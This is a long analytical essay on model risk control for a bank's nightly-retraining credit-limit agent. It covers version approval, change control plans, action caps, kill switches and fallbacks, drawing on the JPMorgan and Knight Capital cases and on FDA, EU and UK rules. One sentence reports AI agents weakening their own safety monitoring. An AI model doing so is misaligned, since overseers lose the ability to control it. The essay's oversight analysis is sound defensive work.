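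The JPMorgan case supports the traditional practice of approving each version before release. An independent recalculation would probably have found the faulty formula, and after a proper parallel run, someone would have had to explain why the reported risk had halved. The bank could also measure the damage and undo the change because it still had a working older version of the model.

The JPMorgan case is much weaker evidence against automatic updating, since people proposed, reviewed and approved the change. The most automatic control, the VaR limit, worked as intended until managers raised it. Dimon told the Subcommittee that he could normally make such a decision in "seconds". One advantage of an agent's nightly update is that no trader is hurrying the validators.

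The new model didn't cause the whole loss, either. In February another risk measure projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion, and a risk manager called the figure "garbage". The traders also exceeded a limit on credit-spread risk for months, by more than 1,000% in mid-April. JPMorgan Chase's own summary, *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), describes the office's judgment, execution and escalation as poor. A perfect model review might have reduced the loss, but it's hard to say by how much.

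### When a supervisor has to approve the change

Approval inside the bank may not be enough for models that determine its capital. In 2012, US rules required a bank to get the OCC's written approval before using an internal model for this purpose. JPMorgan sent the OCC copies of emails about the new VaR model that January, and the OCC asked no questions. In November, the OCC found that some of the bank's VaR models lacked the required approval.

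The European Union's rules on model changes are more detailed. Under its Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank needs its supervisor's permission for a material change to an internal credit risk model and must notify the supervisor of smaller ones. Delegated Regulation 529/2014 listed some changes that counted as material, such as changes to the definition of default, and set numerical thresholds for others. As adopted in 2014, it treated a change as material if it lowered the bank's total risk-weighted assets for credit risk by at least 1.5%, or those of the portfolio the model covers by at least 15%. Increases did not count, presumably because supervisors worry mainly about banks holding too little capital. A rule like this is aimed at the kind of change JPMorgan made.

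Online retraining would strain it. Suppose each nightly update lowers a card portfolio's risk-weighted assets by 0.05%. No single update comes anywhere near 15%, but after a year the total has fallen by

1 − 0.9995³⁶⁵ ≈ 16.7%

The regulation forbids banks from splitting a material change into several smaller ones. This rule addresses banks that deliberately divide a planned change, but with nightly retraining there may be no planned change to divide. A supervisor could measure the cumulative effect of retraining since the last approved version, but the bank would have to save that version and keep running it.

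These rules concern capital, so they would not apply to an agent that only sets card limits. They would matter if the bank also used the agent's default estimates to calculate its capital.

### What banks told the agencies in 2021

In a 2021 request, the CFPB and four other US agencies asked about models that update themselves. They defined "dynamic updating" as the capacity of some AI approaches "to update on their own, sometimes without human interaction". The changes could range from minor adjustments to entirely new elements. The agencies warned that a model might evolve well away from the version reviewers had examined, and that the bank's monitoring thresholds could lose their meaning. They saw similar risks in models that nobody updates, because a review may no longer hold when circumstances change.

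Question 8 asked how banks managed these risks and what hindered the use of such models. It also asked how a bank could tell whether a system was working as intended when the same inputs produced different outputs over time.

The Bank Policy Institute (2021), a trade group for large banks, gave the clearest answer. It described the use of dynamic updating as "relatively limited" and mainly confined to lower-risk work such as marketing. One example was a website that used customers' clicks to choose which page to show. It wrote that banks did not use such models for high-risk purposes "such as credit origination". Changing the limit on an existing card affects customers in much the same way as originating credit, so the same reasoning would seem to exclude the credit-line agent.

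The Bank Policy Institute listed controls that banks might use if they did allow dynamic updating. Developers might simulate how far the model was likely to drift and use the results to set alarm thresholds. They might also specify the retraining schedule in advance, including any changes in data or technique, for validators to review. The list also included tests for unreported updates and a way to return the model to a previously approved state. Some of these controls are closer to approving an update procedure than to approving each version.

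The group acknowledged that logging every change could be burdensome and that banks struggled to define which changes were material enough to need more validation. It also doubted that frequent updates always helped, since they "may not be meaningful" and could miss relationships that develop slowly. Even so, it urged the agencies to encourage dynamic updating and leave the controls flexible. A lobby group has an interest in telling regulators that its members are already careful, so its account is better evidence of what banks considered defensible than of what every bank was doing.

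Other trade groups were less specific. The Consumer Bankers Association's letter has a section titled "Overfitting and Dynamic Updating", but the section is about overfitting and does not say whether the association's members let models update themselves. The Institute of International Finance (2021), a global association of financial firms, agreed that machine learning models should meet the same strict requirements as any other model. In its latest governance survey, 36% of firms applied their existing model risk framework to machine learning, and another 44% had added specific provisions or were developing them. Only nine of the firms were American, and applying the existing framework does not show whether a firm froze each version.

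All of this evidence is more than five years old. In a 2024 review, the Monetary Authority of Singapore found that some banks used automatic updating in fraud detection. The practice may have spread beyond marketing since the earlier evidence was gathered, or it may already have been more varied outside the United States.

### Weeks of review, nightly updates

The main objection to approving every version is that reviewers cannot keep up. KPMG warns that applying traditional frameworks and timelines to AI can turn model risk management into a bottleneck. The Bank Policy Institute has made a similar complaint to the White House's science office. It argued that outdated supervisory frameworks delay AI tools that banks need for fraud detection and cybersecurity, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. Both organizations have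 something to gain, KPMG from selling advice on faster validation and the Bank Policy Institute from lighter supervision.

Solid figures on review time and staffing are hard to find. Neither KPMG nor the 2021 trade group letters give the number of weeks a validation takes or the number of people who work on it. JPMorgan's customary parallel run of several months is one of the few published durations, and it covers only one step.

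Suppose two reviewers need three weeks to review one version of the credit-line agent, or 30 working days between them. Reviewing 365 versions a year would take 10,950 working days. At 220 days per person, the bank would need about 50 full-time reviewers for a single system. Each version would still reach customers three weeks late, by which time the agent would have produced 21 newer ones.

The main drawback of approving every version before use is that the bank would release fewer versions, so customers would deal with an older model. For the credit-line agent, that drawback may be small. Because of the label delay, even a version trained last night was trained on no complete outcomes from the past year. With quarterly releases and three weeks of review, the newest outcomes used to train the version in use would be at most about 16 months old. If 3% of the 400,000 customers default each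 year, one night adds only about 33 defaults to the 12,000 from the previous 12 months.

The agent could learn faster from early signs such as missed payments, but waiting for approval would then do more harm. The harm could be large in fraud detection, because criminals may change their methods within days and banks often learn of a fraud soon after it happens. Approving every version before use is therefore easiest to defend for decisions whose outcomes take a long time to become known.

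A sudden shock is harder to handle. If layoffs make the current version unreliable, the bank must either keep using it during the review, fall back on manual rules, or hurry the reviewers. Hurrying them would repeat the conditions at JPMorgan in January 2012.

### Whether AI reviewers could keep pace

AI tools could do much of the reviewers' work overnight. The CFPB request of 2021 noted that AI could help independent risk managers test larger samples and refer the riskier issues to human analysts. Current systems can also read every change to the code, recalculate results independently and write up the differences. A tool like this would very likely have caught JPMorgan's faulty formula.

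Even a fast reviewer, though, cannot test a version against outcomes that have not happened yet. An AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the agent, especially if both rely on the same underlying model or data. The bank would also have to validate the reviewer and decide what to do when the vendor updates it.

It is also unclear whether an automatic check can count as effective challenge. The agencies evidently had people in mind when they issued the 2011 guidance, since they considered how a bank paid its validators, so applying their three conditions to software is an inference. Competence is the easiest condition to meet, at least for well-defined tests. A program that compares default rates across customer groups will do so the same way on the 300th night as on the first, which one can't expect of a person. But it may not detect that the bank chose the wrong groups.

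The London Whale case illustrates one advantage of software, which is that it has no bonus to protect and an impatient trader cannot pressure it by email. The people who configure it are still open to both influences, so if the agent's developers choose the tests and set the pass marks, the check is no more independent than they are. The Bank Policy Institute describes banks running tests alongside a dynamic updating model "as a part of the model", which may catch faults quickly but is hard to call independent.

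Influence depends on what happens after a refusal. A test that blocks a release has more immediate power than JPMorgan's Model Review Group used in practice. But unlike a human reviewer, a test cannot defend a refusal to management, and a manager who can lower the pass mark can get any version through.

The most plausible reading is that an automatic check can carry out a challenge designed by people, who remain responsible for the design. Independent staff would choose the tests and examine the rejected versions and a sample of those that passed. Asking them to approve every nightly result as well may add little, because someone who has seen 200 passes in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely. They would do better to control the pass marks and scrutinize any request to relax them as closely as they would a new model, particularly when the request comes from the business whose versions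 keep failing.

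## The case for approving the update procedure in advance

Reviewers could do most of their work before any update takes place. They would approve the rule that produces new versions and the conditions under which it may run, instead of approving each version. The bank would write both into a change plan that specifies which updates may go live without new review and which tests they must pass first. Nightly updates that fit the plan would go live automatically, and any other change would wait for a reviewer.

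The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several industry participants thought traditional validation would not be sustainable in its current form as generative and agentic AI spread. In particular, they doubted that reviewers could keep relying on an understanding of how a model turns inputs into outputs.

The rule U turns the present version θ(t) and the new data D(t) into the next version. Once people have chosen U, the nightly versions differ only because the data differ. A reviewer who checks 365 versions a year is studying the results of one decision, so it may make more sense to review the choice of U itself.

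This has two advantages. First, reviewers can establish some properties for all future versions at once. Suppose the first version never lowers a customer's estimated risk when they miss another payment, and U can only produce models with the same property. Then every later version has it too, whatever the data. The same reasoning applies to a cap on how much any single input can change the estimate, but not to accuracy, which depends on what customers do next.

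The second advantage is that reviewers can test the procedure's accuracy on past data. In 2026 they could start with a model as it would have stood in January 2022, give U each night's data in order, and compare three years of versions with the defaults that followed. That would give them about 1,100 updates with known outcomes, whereas tonight's version has none yet. Pooled results from 91 nightly versions cannot show which version went wrong, but they are more useful for judging the procedure, because the versions' average performance is a fair measure of it.

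A replay of 1,100 updates is weaker evidence than it might seem, because consecutive versions share nearly all their data and three years may include one recession or none. The customers in the replay were also responding to limits that another system had set.

### What reviewers would examine

Written out in full, the procedure has a training step and several conditions. Let F be the training step and c(t) the candidate it produces:

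c(t) = F(θ(t), D(t))

U(θ(t), D(t)) = c(t) if D(t) is in A, c(t) is in R and c(t) passes G; otherwise θ(t)

A is the set of data the plan allows, R is the range of permitted change, and G is the approval gate. If any condition fails, the bank keeps yesterday's version.

Reviewers of F would read the code and find out how many months of history it uses and how heavily it weights recent data. They would also test it with bad data, such as a file the system has already processed or an income column full of zeros, to see whether the checks stop the update. If the bank archives each night's data and the random numbers used in training, an auditor can later rebuild any version and confirm that the approved procedure produced it. Any notes the agent keeps that affect its decisions have to count as part of θ, because otherwise the plan covers only part of what changes.

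The rules for A list the permitted data sources and limit how many values can be missing and how far the mix of customers can shift. For the credit-line agent, they would also have to exclude accounts too recent to have an outcome. Because the agent's decisions affect its own training data, the plan might set aside a small random group of accounts whose credit limits follow a fixed rule.

R normally keeps the list of inputs and the model's architecture fixed. It is harder to decide whether U may also adjust hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as how far the weights move in response to each night's data. At the Singapore banks described in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, automatic updates could include retraining on newer data but not changes to hyperparameters. If U may change its own settings, reviewers also have to study the rule for changing them.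 If an agent could rewrite its training code, reviewers would have no fixed procedure to approve.

For G, as for any automatic check, independent reviewers would choose the tests and the pass marks, and lowering a pass mark would count as a change to the plan. A pass also means less if the bank reuses the same test cases every night.

To roll back a faulty update, the bank keeps a fully validated reference version installed and practises restoring it. Restoring it changes the agent's future decisions but not the limits that faulty versions have already set, so the plan also needs a way to find and review the affected accounts. After a year of drift, the reference version may be a poor substitute, and the bank would need to validate a newer one.

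### Change plans in medicine and EU law

The most developed official scheme is for medical software. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally has to submit a significant change to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the changed version. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. A change that follows the plan needs no new submission. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

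A plan under the FDA guidance has three parts. The first describes each intended modification. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against acceptance criteria and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, individually and together. The guidance covers automatic updates as well as those that staff release.

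A 2019 FDA discussion paper illustrates which changes a plan covers, using the example of software that warns intensive care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. If the maker follows its plan and retrains the software to give fewer false alarms without missing more real cases, the change needs no new review. If the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead and the maker wants to advertise this, the change falls outside the plan.

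However, the FDA wants modifications to be specific and few enough for the maker to verify and validate each one. That is narrower than approving U and accepting whatever it produces within broad limits. A plan to retrain nightly on all new data would probably need much more detail about what may change and by how much.

Medical software is also easier to test than the credit-line agent because its old test cases stay valid. If specialists have confirmed a tumour in a scan from 2024, the scan still shows a tumour in 2026, so the maker can keep using it to test new versions. Old credit cases are less reliable, because a customer who repaid in 2024 may have the same recorded characteristics as one who defaults in 2026. Using them in a bank's approval gate can therefore produce the wrong result, and the outcomes of recent cases are not yet known.

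The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a shorter provision. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The credit-line agent would probably count as high-risk if a bank used it on customers in the EU. Before a high-risk system is used, its provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, which is called a conformity assessment. A bank that builds its own agent is the provider. It must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that it did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

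Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning in use, and to its performance, do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant. Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs, a risk that the credit-line agent carries.

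The Act does not specify how precisely a provider must determine a change in advance. A description of U might be enough. But the provision covers changes in performance as well as changes to the system, so a bank would be safer stating the range of error rates it expects and what it will do if the error rate falls outside that range.

These high-risk obligations were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, with a latest start date of December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

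### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors in the UK, Canada and Singapore have addressed models that update themselves, though none has created a formal change plan like the FDA's. A bank that wrote such a plan would be using it to meet the supervisors' broader expectations.

The UK text, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), comes closest to addressing nightly retraining. It was issued by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, and is known as SS1/23. It took effect on May 17, 2024, and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. It covers all their models, including those for lending and pricing. In April 2026 the authority clarified in *LIAF01/26* (2026) that banks do not have to meet these expectations to get that permission.

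SS1/23 describes dynamic models as able to "adapt, recalibrate, or otherwise change autonomously in response to new inputs". The definition includes models whose hyperparameters change automatically, which the Singapore banks ruled out. Under SS1/23, banks should test a dynamic model with a parallel outcomes analysis, as in SR 11-7, when it has changed materially over a period of time, even if no single update was material.

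An earlier draft of the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* would have required models to recalculate their performance test results automatically at every recalibration. Some respondents objected that this would take too much computing and might be impractical for models such as those used in algorithmic trading. The authority's reply to the comments, *PS6/23* (2023), explains that it was concerned about a series of small recalibrations adding up to an untested material change. It therefore merged the rule with the one on material changes.

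The abandoned rule would have been a weak approval requirement at best, because it required banks to produce test results but did not require them to block an update after a bad result. The final version allows less frequent testing but requires the bank to know how much the model has changed. The bank decides how much change is material and over what period.

The Prudential Regulation Authority returned to the subject in October 2025, in its slides for a discussion with banks, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025). It called tracking cumulative non-material changes a practical way to stop a model's behaviour or risk from drifting without oversight. It also warned that monitoring every six months may be too infrequent for a dynamic model. Because such models can deteriorate abruptly, it suggested that banks consider approving fallback models in advance and, in extreme cases,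 having kill switches. The slides give the authority's thinking and add no new rules, but they come close to describing the route back in a change plan.

Canada's version, *Guideline E-23*, takes effect on May 1, 2027. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, published the final text in September 2025, as the law firm Blakes reports in *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*. Its monitoring provision calls for processes to handle "autonomous re-parametrization", meaning that a model changes its own parameters, but does not specify what those processes should be.

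E-23 also lists parameter changes among the events that should prompt a model review, and reviews have to be independent of development. Read literally, this would require a review every night. But the extent and frequency of reviews depend on the model's risk rating, and a separate provision on autonomous re-parametrisation would have little purpose if every update needed a full review. A bank could plausibly argue that reviewers examine the update procedure in depth and that an automatic check they designed serves as the nightly review. OSFI has not said that it would accept this argument.

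Autonomy can also raise a model's risk rating under E-23, and a higher rating brings closer review and monitoring. OSFI wants banks to define their own criteria for material modifications and to prepare contingency plans for models that deteriorate or fail. A retired model can serve as a benchmark or fallback, so a bank could keep the reference version for both purposes.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued its AI risk guidelines on October 7, 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, a timeline of the policy. The provisions on oversight and risk management systems start on October 7, 2027. Those on controls over a system's life cycle, which matter most for retraining, start a year later. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s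 financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the authority plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful for agentic AI.

The authority's 2024 review of bank practice gives a better idea of how a change plan might work there. At most of the banks, control functions had to approve material changes before they went live. The banks kept records of earlier code, data, settings and weights so they could return to a previous version. Some used separate monitoring thresholds for retraining a model and for redeveloping it. A few had kill switches for critical systems such as trading models. The 2026 guidelines do not necessarily require these practices.

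### Who approves, and whether small changes add up

| Scheme | Who approves | What needs new approval or testing | Are small changes added up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | The FDA, together with the device | Significant changes that the plan does not cover | The maker assesses the combined effect of planned changes in advance |
| EU AI Act | For credit scoring, the provider carries out its own assessment | Unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose | No explicit rule |
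| UK, SS1/23 | A person or committee in the bank, advised by validators | Changes that are material by the bank's criteria | Yes, for dynamic models |
| Canada, E-23 | A person or committee in the bank | Model modifications prompt a review, in proportion to risk | No explicit rule |
| Singapore, bank practice in 2024 | Control functions in the bank, for material changes | Fundamental changes, such as a new architecture | No common practice reported |

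The FDA scheme is the only one of the five in which an outside authority approves the plan in advance. This makes it harder for a company to write generous limits for itself. The other schemes rely on the bank's own reviewers being independent, or on a supervisor noticing a bad plan later. Prior approval would be a large step for US bank supervisors, who do not normally approve individual lending models. The closest precedent in banking is the permission banks need for models that determine their capital.

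Adding up small changes is mainly a question of what the bank compares each new version with. Suppose reviewers choose 10,000 customer profiles and have every version of the credit-line agent set a limit for each one. The plan allows the average limit to move by up to $10 from the previous night. If every update raises it by $10, the average will be $3,650 higher after a year, although each update passed. If each $10 change is equally likely to be up or down, the changes largely cancel out, and the typical distance from the starting point after a year is only about

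√365 × $10 ≈ $191

The nightly test cannot distinguish these two cases, but a second test that compares each update with the reference version can. If the plan stops any update that would move the average more than $300 away from the reference version's, the steady rise ends on the 31st night, and the random changes will usually stay within the limit.

Section 515C contains a similar safeguard. Makers can bring some US medical devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare its device with the version from before those changes. A series of planned updates therefore cannot become the baseline for other devices without the FDA's review.

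The reference version must not change automatically, or the same problem will recur more slowly. A bank that replaced it every month with the latest version could let the average limit rise by almost $300 a month without breaking the rule. Choosing a new reference version should therefore require a full validation, even if nobody has changed U.

The average can also stay the same while the agent raises limits by $500 for half of the profiles and cuts them by $500 for the other half. The plan therefore needs to cap changes for groups of customers and for individual decisions, as well as the overall change. Reviewers have to choose the groups before they know where problems will occur.

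### Changes that nobody foresaw

Critics of change plans can object that a plan covers only the changes its authors foresaw, while drift often comes from unexpected events. A bank that wrote a plan in 2019 would hardly have included a pandemic in which unemployment rose sharply while governments supported borrowers' incomes.

The plan has to cover a change's effect on the data, but it doesn't have to predict the cause. If reviewers have tested U on a simulated rise in heavy users' default rate from 10% to 18%, it makes little difference whether layoffs or an epidemic causes the real rise. If the data leave the range in which reviewers tested U, the plan can require a halt and human intervention.

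A bank can define that range using SS1/23, which describes a model's operating boundaries as the range of data used to estimate its parameters, including how the variables move together. Their joint movement matters because values that are ordinary on their own can form an unfamiliar combination. A bank may have seen many customers with high incomes, and many who had nearly reached their credit limit, but almost none who were both. If thousands of them appear, checking each variable separately will not reveal anything unusual.

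The plan also has to specify what stops. The bank could stop the updates and leave the agent running yesterday's version. That prevents the agent from learning from strange data, but yesterday's version may be wrong for the new conditions. Returning to the reference version has the same drawback, probably to a greater degree. Stopping the agent altogether would leave 400,000 limits unchanged, including some that should be cut. A reasonable compromise might be to freeze the updates, suspend limit increases, and have staff decide on the riskiest accounts.

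Deciding when to halt updates also takes judgement. If the permitted range were narrow, staff would have to review the agent so often that the bank would in effect be approving versions by hand again, and it would face pressure to widen the range. The agent could keep updating in conditions the reviewers never tested if the range were wide.

Concept drift is a harder problem because it can occur while the data stay within the tested range. In the layoffs example, only the heavy users' default rate changed, so a halt rule based on inputs would not have triggered. U would eventually learn the new rate, but because labels arrive 12 months late, it would keep training on the old relation for months while the data kept passing the checks.

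The plan could add triggers based on earlier signs, such as missed payments. These would strengthen the reply to the objection, but the bank would still have to choose the signs in advance, and the next shock may show up in different ones. The case for approving the procedure in advance is therefore strongest where outcomes arrive within days, as they often do in fraud detection, because the bank can then base a halt on actual errors.

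For slower decisions, the approval could expire. SS1/23 and E-23 both call for periodic reviews as well as reviews prompted by events. A bank could likewise stop automatic updating after, say, six months unless independent reviewers renew their approval of the change plan. At the first renewal, the reviewers would have early signs such as missed payments but no complete 12-month outcomes, so the first approvals should probably cover only a small share of accounts.

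## The case for limiting what the agent may do

An agent causes harm through its actions, whatever goes on inside it. If the bank's systems let the credit-line agent raise a limit by no more than $1,000, one bad decision about a customer adds at most $1,000 to what the bank can lose on that account. This is true of every version of the agent, including one that nobody has examined. If the agent's internals change too fast for anyone to certify, the bank can put most of its effort into controlling what the agent can do.

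*Beyond the Black Box*, by the consultancy IBM Promontory, argues that the main risk of agents is that they take wrong actions. It says that manually reviewing every action is impractical and that people should design the boundaries within which agents work. At the Bank of England's roundtables, several firms similarly suggested putting more emphasis on guardrails around the outcomes of a whole AI system.

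Limits on actions also avoid the label delay, because the bank knows the same night how much credit the agent has added. They still apply when the agent changes in ways that a review of versions can miss, such as through a new note in its memory.

The 2011 guidance used limits mainly to supplement validation, so making them the main control goes further than the guidance did. A closer precedent is a legally binding rule in securities trading. One broker that broke it lost $460 million.

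### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a broker whose trades made up about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated its failure and issued a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders and split them into smaller ones for the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

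In 2012 Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on August 1. The new code reused a flag, a yes/no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the code on the router's eight servers in stages, and a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

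From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders however many shares it had already traded.

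In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and a $3.15 billion short position (shares sold but not owned) in 74 others. The price of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. While the system kept trading, staff looked for the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there too. Knight lost more than $460 million.

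Most of Knight's controls applied to orders before they reached the router, so they could not catch a fault inside it. Knight had no adequate check on the router's output, such as a comparison of outgoing orders with incoming ones, and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. A price cap did not apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that would automatically block further orders.

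The unexplained trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second, so at that average pace the account would have passed its limit within the first second. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring tool sent no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Some strategies in another of the firm's trading groups shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits, so Knight knew how to build such a control.

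The SEC thought that a second technician's check could have prevented the event, so the case also supports careful review before release. But a reviewer would have had to notice the missed server, whereas an enforced capital limit would have stopped the orders even if nobody at Knight remembered that Power Peg existed. The router did not learn from data, so the case is more relevant to the speed of automated actions than to retraining.

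### How the market access rule works

Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies it both to brokers that trade directly on an exchange and to those that give customers direct access.

Brokers must have controls designed to block an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. Suppose a customer with a $50 million threshold has used $44 million and has another $5 million in orders waiting to trade. A new order for 40,000 shares at $50 would add $2 million and bring the total to $51 million, so the system rejects it. The waiting orders have to count because they may all trade at once. Knight's position limits for its trading groups left them out.

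The other kind is an order that looks like an error. To find these, the system compares each order's price and size with set ranges and checks for duplicates and unusual totals over a short period.

All these checks use only the order and a running total. They work the same way whether a trader, a fixed formula or an agent retrained last night produced the order, so the broker doesn't need to revalidate them each time the agent changes. It does need to review whether the thresholds still make sense. The rule requires a review at least once a year and an annual certification by the chief executive.

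Knight shows how a firm can go through these steps and still lack the limit it needs. Its compliance department concluded in 2011 that the firm satisfied the rule. The assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and nobody considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without checking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case, the first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

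### Caps for the credit-line agent

The market access rule does not cover card limits, but a bank could build the same kind of check. Suppose it lets the agent raise any one account's limit by at most $1,000 a week and make at most 2,000 increases a day. A credit officer reviews the results every seven days. The most credit the agent can add before the review is

7 × 2,000 × $1,000 = $14 million

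Without the daily cap, the agent could raise all 400,000 limits in one night and add $400 million. The total would have no upper bound if there were no cap per account.

The $14 million is new exposure, and the loss would normally be much smaller. If every customer spent the whole increase, 20% of them defaulted and the bank recovered nothing, it would lose $2.8 million. The calculation doesn't use the agent's accuracy, so it stays valid after every update.

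The maximum depends on the review taking place on time. If the credit officer is away and the review slips to four weeks, the maximum rises to $56 million. The bank could prevent this by making the agent's permission to raise limits expire every seven days unless someone renews it.

Reductions in credit limits need caps as well, because a faulty version of the agent could cut thousands of limits and leave customers with declined cards. But a cap also delays justified cuts. If layoffs make 20,000 accounts much riskier, an agent that may cut 2,000 limits a day needs ten days to deal with them. The bank could let staff raise the cap temporarily, though a temporary increase in a risk limit contributed to JPMorgan's trading losses in 2012.

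The bank also has to limit what the agent can access. In its June 2026 consultation on AI, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, warned that an agent with a minor task can do serious harm if it has access to sensitive data or important systems. The credit-line agent needs permission to change limits, but not to send payments or edit customers' addresses. The FSB found that some banks approve each agent for use within defined boundaries and record those boundaries in their inventory.

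Knight's experience suggests putting the caps at the last step before an action takes effect, which here is the system that stores card limits. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, so the caps must also be kept where the agent cannot change them.

### Delays and human approval

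A delay is most useful before a step that is hard to reverse. If the agent raises a customer's credit limit, the bank can lower it again but cannot take back money the customer has already spent. The bank could hold each batch of increases for 48 hours before telling customers, which would give a program time to compare the batch with earlier ones and staff time to cancel it. The delay achieves nothing if nobody checks the batch. It also works poorly for stopping suspicious payments, because the agent has to act before the money leaves.

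Having a person approve the agent's actions beforehand is often called "human in the loop", and having a person supervise the agent and be able to intervene is called "human on the loop". Morrison Foerster writes that under the OCC's framework, the choice between them may depend on factors such as whether the action is reversible and how many actions there are.

The credit-line agent takes too many actions for people to approve each one. If it changes 2,000 limits a night and a careful check takes five minutes, the bank needs about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 reviewers. The reviewers would probably soon approve most cases by habit. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) cites a warning that a human in the loop can become an "empty procedural shell".

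Approval works better for a small number of selected cases. The agent could make increases of up to $1,000 itself and send larger ones to a credit officer. Reviewing forty of the larger increases a night would take a little over three hours. In October 2026 the FSB called for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). IBM Promontory suggests basing the triggers on the size of a transaction, its effect on the customer, regulatory sensitivity and the agent's uncertainty. Uncertainty is the least reliable of these, because the estimate usually comes from the same model that may be wrong.

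Supervision takes less work, but the supervisor has to be able to act in time. At Knight, people watched the positions grow and could not stop them. The credit-line agent is easier to supervise because it could decide overnight and apply its changes at noon, giving staff the morning to check totals and unusual cases. For faster or busier agents, the FSB accepts in its June consultation that people cannot continuously monitor individual decisions and recommends adding AI that monitors other AI, as The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports.

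### Suspension and fallback

With automatic suspension, a separate program stops the agent when a measure crosses a set threshold. One useful measure is the share of the agent's requests that the caps reject. If that share is normally 1% and one night it rises to 15%, something has probably changed, even though none of the rejected changes reached a customer. The program could then block all increases and alert staff.

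Suspension should also stop the nightly retraining. Otherwise, an agent that returns after a week will be seven versions newer than the one staff investigated. Someone outside the business that runs the agent should approve the restart, since a card division loses income while limits stay frozen and so has an incentive to restart too soon. Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that US examiners now ask banks about kill switches.

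The bank then needs another way to manage 400,000 accounts. A simple fallback could be two fixed rules: no limit goes up, and the bank cuts the limit of anyone two payments behind to their current balance. These rules would do worse than the agent in normal times, but staff can test them completely and apply them by hand if necessary. The reference version would usually make better decisions than the rules, but it needs most of the same data as the agent, so a broken data feed could disable both.

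The bank has to rehearse switching to its fallback, because going back to an earlier state can cause harm, as Knight found when it removed its new code. IBM Promontory adds that staff may lose the ability to do the work manually as agents take it over. It also notes that a failing agent may keep running and make plausible but wrong decisions, so a monitor that only detects outages will not trigger the fallback.

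### Small errors repeated thousands of times

Caps on individual actions stop large errors better than small ones that add up. Knight's 4 million trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on order size would probably have let nearly all of them through. If the credit-line agent used its full allowance every week, it would add $728 million of credit in a year, or $1,820 per account, without exceeding any cap. Each weekly review would show the same $14 million increase, which would look normal to reviewers after a few months.

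Bias is harder to see because it may not change the total. Suppose a new version of the agent gives customers in one region $30 less than similar customers elsewhere each time it changes a limit. Every decision is within the caps, and the agent could offset the difference with slightly larger increases for everyone else.

The bank can limit totals and differences between customer groups as well as single actions. A yearly ceiling on credit growth of, say, $200 million would stop the steady increase after about 14 weeks at the maximum rate. To control bias, the bank could compare the average change for similar customers in different groups and suspend the agent if the gap exceeds a set amount.

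This comparison has to cover many nights. Suppose the agent changes 200 limits a night in each of two groups, and individual changes have a standard deviation of $300. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$300 × √(2/200) = $30

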